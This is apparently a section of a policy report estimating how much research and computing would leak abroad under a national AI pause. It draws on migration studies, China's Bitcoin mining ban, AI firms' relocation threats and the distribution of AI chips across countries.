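Moving is much easier within a country. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, also used patents to track "star scientists" across American states from 1977 to 2010. These were the top 5 per cent of scientists by number of patents over the previous ten years. For each pair of states, they looked at whether more scientists moved from one to the other after the tax difference between them changed. This method separates the effect of taxes from that of lasting attractions such as Silicon Valley, which draws scientists to California despite its high taxes. The moves followed the tax changes rather than preceding them, which also suggests that taxes were the cause.

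Moretti and Wilson found a long-run elasticity of 1.8 for the flow of star scientists between states, rather than the number living in a state. If after-tax income in Texas rises by 1 per cent relative to California, the net flow of star scientists from California to Texas eventually rises by 1.8 per cent. Few scientists move between any two states in a given year, so the increase is small. They calculate that a 1 per cent rise in a state's after-tax income increases its number of star scientists by 0.4 per cent a year, until relative taxes change again.

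New York, for example, cut its top tax rate from 7.5 to 6.85 per cent in 2006. By one estimate, the cut brought in about three more star scientists a year, or 30 over a decade, which would increase the state's total by 2.6 per cent.

The 0.4 per cent includes arrivals from other states, so it isn't strictly comparable with the elasticity of 0.03 for native inventors in the international study, but it is more than ten times as large after one year and keeps accumulating. A scientist who moves from Sacramento to Austin needs neither a visa nor a new language. A pause in California alone would therefore probably displace a much larger share of researchers than a national pause, though most of those who left California would stay in the United States.

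The effect was smaller in the first year after a tax change and grew afterward, because people and firms need time to relocate. A six-month pause might end before many of them had moved.

Companies also shifted their scientists between states. When the share of profit a company could keep after state corporate tax rose by 10 per cent, the average firm's share of star scientists in that state rose by 0.7 percentage points. Personal taxes had no effect on where firms placed their scientists, so scientists who moved for lower personal taxes seem to have done so mainly by changing employers.

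University scientists didn't respond to personal taxes. Moretti and Wilson suggest that colleagues, prestige and other rewards matter more to them. Some researchers at frontier labs may have similar priorities. They would probably tolerate a pay cut better than most but might be especially unhappy about losing the work.

### California's billionaire tax

People can also leave before a rule takes effect. In October 2025 a health-care union in California filed a ballot measure for a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the worldwide wealth of billionaires. It would apply to billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, so they had at most three months to decide whether to leave.

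According to Fortune (2026), six of California's 214 billionaires left in time to avoid a billionaire tax. They were fewer than 3 per cent of the group but would have paid $27 billion, about a quarter of the revenue supporters expected. Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, estimated that publicly confirmed departures had removed 28.6 per cent of the wealth the state could tax.

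Others doubted that everyone on such lists had left. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, described Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, as still considering a move in July. Saez had given unpaid advice on the measure, so he wasn't neutral. But Page and Brin are two of the four people who hold about 40 per cent of Californian billionaires' wealth, so whether they are counted as having left can change the estimate a great deal.

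California voters rejected the wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent after billionaires spent $378 million against it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). They also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*).

Brin bought a $42 million house on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe in case the tax passed, but also spent more than $100 million on the campaign against it, according to Croucher (2026), in *California’s Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox*. Firms that can afford to leave during a pause could often afford to fight it too, and they would use the threat of leaving as one of their arguments.

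A billionaire can change his tax residence without moving his company, whereas a researcher who wants to continue halted work has to move the work as well. So the number of billionaires who left is a poor guide to how many researchers would leave. The timing of the moves is more relevant, because if Congress passed a pause with a start date six months away, labs could use those months to transfer people, code and weights while that was still legal.

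### Non-compete clauses in Michigan

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for another company in the same industry, usually for a year or two after leaving a job. Michigan banned such clauses from 1905 until 1985, CBS News reported. In *Regional disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming studied what happened to the state's inventors after the law changed.

They describe the change as inadvertent. That makes it a good natural experiment, because lawmakers weren't responding to engineers who were already leaving, and engineers had no reason to leave in anticipation of it.

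Marx and colleagues found that non-compete clauses drove skilled workers out of states that enforced them and into states that didn't. The effect was stronger among people who collaborated more and whose work had more influence. Top knowledge workers became twice as likely to leave Michigan as their counterparts were to leave the comparison states, according to Marx's account of the study in Michigan Public's *Non-compete clauses contribute to Michigan brain drain, study says* (2015). Trouble in Michigan's car industry might also have pushed engineers out, but it wouldn't explain why they favoured states that didn't enforce the clauses.

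This rule resembles a pause more closely than a tax does, because it limited the work people could do. An engineer who wanted to leave her employer could either spend a year or two outside her speciality or move to California and continue in it. But unlike a researcher on a halted project, she could stay in her old job for as long as she liked. She could also get around the rule without leaving the country.

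A doubled departure rate may still be low. Doubling the Carnegie group's rate of 2 per cent a year would give 4 per cent, well below the 10 per cent in the worked example.

The Michigan result is a problem for governments that hope to keep researchers at home by restricting whom they can work for, because a restriction that applies only within the country gives the best researchers an extra reason to leave.

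### The American research cuts of 2025 and 2026

Like a pause, cuts to research funding take away researchers' work. In 2025 the National Science Foundation terminated about $1 billion in grants and the National Institutes of Health cancelled more than $1.8 billion, according to *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad* (Scoles, 2026). Courts and Congress prevented or reversed some of the administration's cuts. But by early 2026, more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics had lost or left their jobs because of reductions in the federal workforce.

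Other countries tried to recruit the unhappy scientists. Canada put more than $1 billion into attracting foreign scientists and bringing Canadians home, and the European Union committed hundreds of millions to similar programmes. European governments also sped up visas.

In the Nature poll of March 2025, near the start of the cuts, 75 per cent of respondents were considering leaving. Among the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who replied, 803 out of 1,030, or 78 per cent, were considering it.

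Data on actual departures are much harder to find than data on intentions to leave. The Associated Press noted in *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (Fortune, 2026) that there is no way to quantify the change nationally, but the story cites partial evidence. Physics PhD graduates left the United States in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years. More than half of the states had lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, though some of those states may have lost only a few.

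Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities told the Associated Press that almost any university's vice president for research could name one or two top faculty members who had left. An exodus can be noticeable even when nearly everyone stays. If a hypothetical university with 1,000 researchers lost two stars and 20 less prominent people, it would have lost only about 2 per cent of its researchers. Boston Consulting Group's figures also give no sign of a worldwide surge, as they show fewer moves by people with doctorates in 2025.

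AI researchers provide a rougher but more useful measure of the gap between intending to leave and leaving. In the 2019 survey, 63 per cent of those in the United States gave themselves more than a one-in-four chance of moving abroad within three years. At the Carnegie group's rate, about 7 per cent would leave American institutions in that time, or roughly one for every nine who gave themselves that chance. The same ratio would reduce Nature's 75 per cent to about 8 per cent over three years.

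That discount may be too large for a pause. The people in the 2019 survey could keep good jobs by staying, and people who had just lost their projects might act on their intentions more often. A more cautious approach is to assume that one in four of those who say they might leave will do so. If a poll during a pause found that 60 per cent of researchers might leave, a reasonable forecast would be that 6 to 15 per cent of researchers leave within three years. Some of them would have left anyway or would take other kinds of work abroad, so the leakage would be smaller than that.

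Surveys may be better for detecting a change of mood than for predicting how many people will leave. In March 2025, the share of junior biomedical scientists who expected to stay in the United States was about 20 percentage points lower than the share who recalled expecting to stay six months earlier, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune. Their memories may have exaggerated the change, but a shift that large probably reflects some real change of mood.

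The movers journalists interviewed generally had a job waiting. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist, moved from California to the University of Helsinki with her husband and daughter after delays to federal grants. She was also worried about gun violence and school safety. Kenneth Long, a physicist, moved to France through a recruitment scheme run by the country's national research centre. *After Trump's re-election, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K* (Hamilton, 2026) profiled three more who were leaving for British universities. Reporters tend to find people whose moves worked out, so these cases can't show how many others applied and got nothing.

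A university can take on a marine scientist by providing a salary and some laboratory space. But a frontier AI researcher needs far more computing power than most universities have, so similar recruitment schemes would probably attract people to smaller-scale AI research more easily than to the work the pause had halted.

### The chemists who fled Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities. Many fled the country, and some continued their careers in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), Moser, Voena and Waldinger measured the émigré chemists' contribution to American industry.

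*German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (NBER, 2014) compared American patenting in the research fields of émigré chemists with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Both groups worked in areas where German science was strong, so a general boom in those areas wouldn't explain a difference. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields and stayed high into the 1950s.

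The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to flourish in America anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues repeated the comparison using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, since the Nazis did not base dismissals on a field's prospects in America. They again found a substantial rise in invention.

Most of the gain came from new researchers whom the émigrés drew into their fields. Americans already working in those fields didn't become more productive. A few experts can therefore have an effect much larger than their own output if they settle somewhere with the students, employers and money needed to build on what they know.

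The worked example leaves this out. It counts only what the emigrants themselves produce, which adds 3 units to the 40 units of frontier work already done outside the pausing state. If their arrival raised all foreign frontier work by 31 per cent, it would add about 12 units, and the leakage rate would be 21 per cent instead of 5. That estimate is probably too high for AI in the first few years, since new researchers need time to learn the field and foreign labs already employ many experts.

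Physicists' contribution is hard to measure because much of their work was secret and they rarely patented it, as Moser and colleagues explained in a brief for the Cato Institute. Physicists might still seem a closer comparison, given their part in building the atomic bomb.

The German case is useful mainly as evidence of what a host country could gain, and of how long the gain could last after the original policy ended. It doesn't help estimate how many AI researchers would leave because of a pause, since they would keep their citizenship and their right to do other work, and nobody would be threatening their lives.

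### Who is most likely to leave

The evidence is strongest for people living outside their home country. Foreign inventors responded far more to taxes than natives did, perhaps because they had fewer family ties where they lived and already knew how to move. In a pause, foreign staff would also face pressure from visa deadlines. Staff who came as students and have since become citizens may behave more like natives.

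Highly paid people also moved more. The star inventors in Akcigit and colleagues' study changed country more than six times as often as inventors outside the top 5 per cent. But pay may not be the reason, since better inventors also attract more offers. A very high salary can also keep someone in place if no foreign employer will match it. During a pause, a well-funded lab abroad might match such a salary, but a university almost certainly wouldn't.

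None of these studies counted job offers directly, but the moves American scientists made after the funding cuts suggest that an offer matters a great deal, because someone who had only vaguely wanted to leave then has a date, a salary and a visa application to make.

There is less evidence about teams. Michigan's more collaborative inventors were more affected, but that may be because their collaborators told them about jobs elsewhere. The finding that a company's local research keeps inventors in place suggests that people value working near their colleagues. They would probably be more willing to move if those colleagues came too, though none of these studies followed whole teams.

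A firm that transferred a team to its own office abroad would provide both the job offer and the colleagues, so such transfers could push departures well above the rates in these studies. Watching for transfers could warn a government earlier than polling researchers would, because a firm has to apply for visas and find computing power before its team can start work.

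## Companies that moved, or threatened to move, to escape rules

"Relocation" can mean three things. A company can move its legal seat by registering itself or its parent elsewhere, move its staff, or move the regulated activity. Only moving the activity lets work restricted by a pause continue abroad. Most headlines are about legal seats and headquarters, which are the easiest to move.

In May 2020 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he would move the company's headquarters out of California immediately, because county officials wouldn't let its car factory reopen during the pandemic. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in December 2021, but by then Musk was blaming expensive housing and a lack of room to expand. The factory stayed in California. In 2024 Tesla also moved its state of incorporation from Delaware to Texas, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package.

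Moving its legal registration abroad might partly protect a lab from one penalty under a pause. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty" under the superintelligence bill, but an American court can't dissolve a company registered in Ireland. The court could presumably still stop that company from doing business in the United States.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The closest precedent for a pause is China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, which outlawed a type of computing work in the country that did the most of it. Miners around the world, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's accounts. They run machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a puzzle, and whoever guesses right adds the next batch of transactions and collects new coins. The hashrate, the total number of guesses per second, measures how much computing power is used for mining.

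*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) put China's share of the bitcoin hashrate at 75.5 per cent in September 2019 and 46 per cent in April 2021, so it was shrinking well before the government announced its ban on mining in May. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June, roughly China's whole share at that point, so Chinese miners seem to have switched off almost together.

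By 21 December the network was nearly back to its old size, and in February 2022 it set a record, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The Centre, where Rauchs worked, also estimated where the mining went:

| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
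| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The figure of zero for China is almost certainly wrong. The data come from a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings), which locate members by internet address. A miner in Sichuan who routed his connection through Germany would appear to be in Germany. The figures for August showed 9 per cent of the hashrate in Germany and Ireland, although the Centre knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

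In September China's reported share jumped to 22 per cent. The Centre doubted that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. It thought many miners had probably carried on in secret all along, using foreign connections at first and Chinese ones once they felt safer. If so, the August figures overstate how much mining had left China.

The January figures allow a rough estimate of leakage. If the network before the ban is counted as 100 units, 46 were in China. When the network regained that size around the end of the year, about 21 units were in China and 79 elsewhere. China had lost 25 units and the rest of the world had gained 25, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives a leakage rate of 100 per cent. The true rate at that point was probably lower, because mining abroad was growing anyway, with American hashrate up by two-thirds in the first half of 2021. By the same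 comparison, the ban had stopped only a little over half of China's mining.

### How the machines left, and how mining came back

Much of the move consisted of shipping machines. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023), which draws on three months of fieldwork there, describes trucks loaded with machines crossing into the country. The head of sales at a large Kazakh mining company, which had just built a 180-megawatt site, was getting dozens of calls a day from people in China looking for somewhere to plug in their machines. Other Chinese owners sold their machines, and a dealer in Astana quickly found local buyers for them. So the regulated activity could move abroad without the company that used to do it, and with few or none of its staff.

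Kazakhstan's electricity consumption rose by 8 per cent in 2021, instead of the usual 1 or 2 per cent, and in January 2022 a blackout left the south of the country without power for about twelve hours. By mid-March the authorities had announced the closure of 106 mining sites, 55 of which shut voluntarily. One owner told Estecahandy that police had closed her small sites after she declared them for tax, while undeclared sites she knew of kept running.

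Russia had plenty of energy and a border with China, yet its share of cryptocurrency mining fell too. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggested that the Russian central bank's campaign to outlaw mining had put people off. The United States gained the most, and more than half of its mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. Cheap power, spare hosting space and favourable state laws may all have attracted miners. An AI lab that moved abroad to escape rules would have even more reason to choose a country whose rules were likely to last, because moving again would be much harder.

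People still mine bitcoin in China, although the ban remains in place. Hashrate Index, an industry tracker, put the country's share of world mining at 14 per cent at the end of October 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). CryptoQuant, a data firm, estimated 15 to 20 per cent. These figures come from different sources than Cambridge's, so they don't show that mining has fallen since 2022. Sales of mining machines point to a recovery. Canaan, the second-largest maker, earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024. One miner in Xinjiang said people there mine with electricity that the province can't send elsewhere. Some local governments had also built more data centres than they needed.

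### Why mining moved so easily, and where frontier AI differs

*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains why Bitcoin mining is so mobile. The machines are easy to ship, whole installations fit in containers, and a site needs few workers and can run without a grid connection. Many Chinese miners also had practice, because they moved their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap.

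The way Bitcoin pays miners also encourages mining to move elsewhere when one country bans it. The puzzle's difficulty adjusts periodically to the hashrate, so over time the network issues new coins at about the same rate however many machines are running. If China's miners switch off, everyone else's share of the coins goes up, which draws in more machines until the hashrate is back where it started. Ibañez and colleagues conclude that a ban will not permanently reduce mining unless it lowers the price of bitcoin. It can raise worldwide emissions if mining moves from a country with clean electricity to one that burns coal. Some people fear that a pause would similarly send AI research to less careful labs.

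If a leading AI lab halted, others could win its customers and would have a better chance of being first, but foreign labs would have to build better models to benefit. This pull is weaker than the one in bitcoin mining, where the remaining miners share a fixed supply of new coins. When other miners shut down and the puzzle's difficulty fell, a miner in Texas earned more coins from the same machines within weeks.

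Mining machines also differ from AI chips because each works on its own, so an owner can put a hundred in one country and a hundred in another. A student in Almaty told Estecahandy about a three-bedroom flat where running machines filled two rooms. The chips in a frontier training run have to exchange results constantly over very fast links, so labs put thousands of them in one place. Labs also need engineers who know how to keep the run going, and a hosting company in Kazakhstan can't supply those.

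A mining machine can only mine, so after the ban its owner could ship it, sell it, scrap it or break the law. But unless an AI pause also banned existing models, a lab could still use its chips to serve customers and run permitted research, and it would earn money by leaving them where they were.

### What AI companies have threatened, and what they did

AI companies have often predicted that rules would drive business away. OpenAI has done so most visibly:

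| Date | Threat or warning | Stated reason | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would "cease operations" in the EU if it couldn't comply | The EU's draft AI Act | Stayed; Altman said two days later that it had no plans to leave |
| August 2024 | It warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California | SB 1047, a state AI safety bill | Stayed; the governor vetoed the bill |
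| September 2025 | Its leaders had reportedly discussed leaving California | State obstacles to its restructuring | Stayed, and agreed to keep its headquarters there |

Altman's European remark was about leaving a market rather than relocating, since OpenAI's headquarters and main research were already in San Francisco. He had also said OpenAI would try to comply first, as DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* noted. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said legislators would not be blackmailed. In The Decoder's (2023) view, OpenAI had never meant to give Google a market of more than 500 million customers.

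Companies have delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, while it dealt with privacy regulators. In July 2024 Meta said it would hold back a model that handled images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until April 2025 and blamed a competition law. All three companies kept developing their products and changed only where they offered them. Meta also continued to employ AI researchers in Paris.

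California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. OpenAI argued in a letter that Congress should make such rules and that the bill would slow innovation. A coalition warned in a letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that the cost of compliance could drive businesses out of the state.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called the claim that it would drive companies out of California a "tired argument" that the industry had also made about the state's data privacy law. In a reply saved by Longterm Wiki, he pointed out that the bill would cover any company doing business in California, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither side's position was tested (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds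 to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

A milder successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Their staying is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a pause, because a company can publish a safety plan and keep training models as before.

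### OpenAI's argument with California

In 2025, OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, a condition of a $19 billion funding deal. California's attorney general could have sued to block the change, and OpenAI executives discussed leaving the state if he obstructed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said OpenAI had no concrete plans to move.

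Stocktwits' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State’s Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan* described leaving California as a last resort that would be difficult because of where OpenAI's researchers were. Leaving probably wouldn't have ended the state's scrutiny, since OpenAI was already incorporated in Delaware and California supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold charitable assets in the state.

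On 27 October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). He agreed not to object to the company's restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California and give 21 days' notice before moving them. OpenAI's directors can still put their legal duties ahead of this promise. The agreement attributes much of the company's growth to being in California, with its "talent and ideas". OpenAI had good reason to flatter the state while negotiating with its Attorney General, but where its researchers live suggests that the praise was sincere.

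Delaware reviewed the same deal separately. Its attorney general announced on 28 October that she had no objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of major governance changes among the terms. Being incorporated in Delaware therefore gave the company a second regulator but did not free it from the first.

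The talk of leaving may or may not have helped OpenAI get its deal. A company can benefit from a threat it never intends to carry out, which is a good reason not to count threats as evidence of future moves.

### The pause bills of 2026

No AI company appears to have publicly threatened to move abroad over the 2026 pause bills. Critics have instead warned that China would gain ground. When Sanders announced the superintelligence bill in early September, ITIF (2026) said it would give China a strategic advantage because China would carry on. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, made a similar complaint about the data-centre moratorium, according to an Associated Press story on KIRO 7. Neither he nor ITIF predicted that American companies would leave.

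Companies' silence about leaving isn't very reassuring, because they have little reason to threaten to leave over bills they expect to fail. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the superintelligence bill would get. A threat could also backfire. Sanders and Casar want the United States to use export controls and work with allies to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world, and a lab that announced a plan to build it in Singapore would strengthen their argument for doing so.

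Some states and towns have restricted data-centre construction. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, according to *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026). It lasts up to a year and covers new sites able to draw at least 50 megawatts, but exempts projects whose applications for certain permits were already complete.

More than 300 local moratoriums on data centers in the US have had little effect on planned projects. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the projects and found that the bans were likely to delay only three of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three make up about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, or 11 per cent. The count excludes a pause in Texas. Most bans did not cover a project's site, did not apply to the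 permit it needed, or came at the wrong time to delay it. Because so few developers had to move, the bans don't show that developers would stay put under restrictions that did affect them.

### Why companies stay, and how a market gives a state power over foreign firms

A company that moves away has to replace what its old location provided. For a frontier lab, that means customers, investors who know the business, suppliers of chips and power, and a large pool of experienced staff. A pause would weaken the staff pool, since some people would gradually leave or move as a group, but the customers would remain.

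A state can impose its rules on companies based elsewhere if they want to sell there. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they trained it, and fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies often find it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect.

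A pausing state could use its market in the same way, by banning the sale of any model that someone trained in breach of the pause, even abroad. A lab thinking of leaving would then have to earn more from its new models in other countries than it lost at home. Ignoring the cost of moving, if the lab earns a share *m* of its revenue in the pausing state, it breaks even when:

rise in revenue elsewhere = m ÷ (1 − m)

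A lab that earns half its revenue in the pausing state would have to double its sales elsewhere to make up for losing that market. If it earned a quarter of its revenue there, its sales elsewhere would have to rise by 33 per cent, and if it earned a tenth, by only 11 per cent. A large market such as the United States or the EU could therefore keep labs from leaving much more easily than a small country could.

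This assumes that a lab that stays keeps all its revenue, which becomes less likely the longer a pause lasts. If a lab earned half its revenue at home, but staying would lose it a fifth of its total revenue to foreign rivals with improving models, its revenue elsewhere would have to rise by 60 per cent, rather than 100, to make up for leaving. The pausing state can protect its labs' sales at home by keeping those rivals' new models out, but it can't protect their sales in other countries.

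A sales ban also wouldn't restrain a lab that doesn't sell in the pausing state. A state-funded lab in China could ignore it. So could a company that gives away its model weights, since people in the pausing state could download them, though the state could punish businesses that used them.

Companies may also move to reach foreign markets. The Chinese start-up Manus moved to Singapore in 2025, apparently to be closer to foreign customers and investors.

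### How strong a push a pause would be

In most of the AI cases, companies could follow the rules at a tolerable cost, and they mostly stayed and did so. Those cases are a poor guide to how labs would respond to a pause, which would leave them no legal way to continue the halted work at home. Of all the cases here, only the mining ban put companies under that much pressure, and much of the work left within months.

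How strongly a pause would push firms abroad would depend on what it left legal. A lab with a billion-dollar business in existing models would have a lot to protect by staying if it could still sell them, even if it couldn't develop new ones. If the pause banned that business too, the lab's position would be much closer to that of a cryptocurrency miner facing a ban, though the lab would have far more trouble finding a site with enough electricity.

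A start-up has less to keep it at home. If a few researchers left a halted lab to found a company in London, they would have no American revenue to lose, so *m* would be zero and the threat of a sales ban would matter only once they had something to sell. If the founders could get enough chips, the work would move abroad even though no existing company had moved its legal seat, staff or headquarters.

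## Where the computing power is, and whether halted work could reach it

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and American companies design or own much of the rest. A few researchers who left a halted American lab for London could rent an office within a week, but they would have far more trouble getting chips. This is the best reason to doubt that other countries could resume most of the work an American pause would stop. It doesn't apply to a pause in a smaller country. If Britain paused alone, its researchers could move to the United States and use the computing power there.

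### Who has the chips

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Nvidia's newer B300 counts as about two and a half H100s. The measure leaves out memory, so it can be misleading. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so it runs finished models much better than 0.15 of an H100 would.

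Using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives a later estimate of about 20 million. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the total may now be around 50 million.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of this compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for everyone else. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the two countries a combined 90 per cent, but it relies on an older count of large clusters. Epoch AI's newer estimate uses customs records, which should also cover chips in smaller installations.

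Counts of data centres are a poor substitute for these figures, because most data centres store files and run websites. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, but China has far more AI compute than Britain.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of their chips are in other countries, but the companies still have to obey American law. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it, mostly from American cloud companies, which might not be legally able to keep supplying a lab that left the United States.

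Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These estimates are rough. DeepMind's figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research (including training). If the others did the same, frontier research at the five labs used about 3 million H100-equivalents.

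About 3.6 million AI chips were outside the United States and China at that time. To continue all of their research there, the labs would have needed about 85 per cent of those chips, which other people were already using. An American pause therefore couldn't have sent the whole industry abroad at once. But a tenth of the research would have needed only about 300,000 chips, which a single large site can now supply.

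The supply of AI chips also depends on the few countries that make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and two South Korean firms and one American firm lead the supply of the fast memory these chips need. The American firm Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. A chip in Malaysia can be subject to Malaysian law because of where it is, to Singaporean law because of who owns it, and to American export rules because of who designed it.

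### Which countries could host a large training run

The largest AI data centre by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had only 7 per cent as much computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for the site's computing hardware. The 7 per cent is consistent with Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which puts Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents in August. Epoch AI has since raised that figure to 1,475,000, which puts Horinger at between 5 and 6 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Colossus 2 also gets about two and a half times as much computing capacity from each megawatt, so China's plentiful electricity only partly makes up for its weaker chips.

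These estimates come largely from satellite images of cooling equipment. About four in five of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Estimates of compute can be further off, since the analysts must also work out which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists one revision that month that cut the estimate for another Huawei site from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000. The database covered only about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September, so it may have missed large Chinese sites.

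The table shows the largest training run that some foreign sites could each complete in 100 days if one lab could use the whole site. The figures rest on the same assumption as before, that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | Unknown | 2 × 10²⁷ |
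| Stargate UAE | 253,000 due in December 2026 | Probably G42 | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | Huawei | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Humain's first batch, Saudi Arabia | About 45,000 planned | Humain | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Glomfjord, Norway | Very roughly 20,000 | Nscale or its customers | 7 × 10²⁵ |

Even the Norwegian site could pass the superintelligence bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days, so a lab could do forbidden work in many countries. Training a model better than the best American ones would be much harder, and only the Malaysian site is close to the American sites in size.

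That site is in Johor, just across the water from Singapore. The figure in Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) is partly a projection, since Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from March, when about 282,000 H100-equivalents were running and the last four buildings looked nearly finished. According to BeBeez, DayOne, which runs the site, has worked with Oracle to serve the Chinese company ByteDance. If customers get access to the chips through an American company like Oracle, the US government can order that company to stop. If a Malaysian or Singaporean company owns the chips, the US government can block further sales to it, but the chips already installed will keep running.

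Refusing to service chips already installed would take a long time to have much effect. If a tenth of a site's working chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, the site would still have 81 per cent of its capacity after two years. The owner would probably worry more about missing the next generation of chips, so threatening to withhold future supplies is likely to be more effective than any control over the installed ones.

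The United Arab Emirates depends more visibly on American permission. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) showed no working compute at the site in November, but projected 253,000 H100-equivalents in December and about 2 million by early 2028. The local company G42 is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. Export agreements reportedly allow 100,000 of the newest Nvidia chips a year. If the American government imposed a pause, it could stop those shipments and tell both operators to halt training. The Emirates' largest listed government project now operating is a cloud service in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips, equivalent to perhaps 10,000 H100s.

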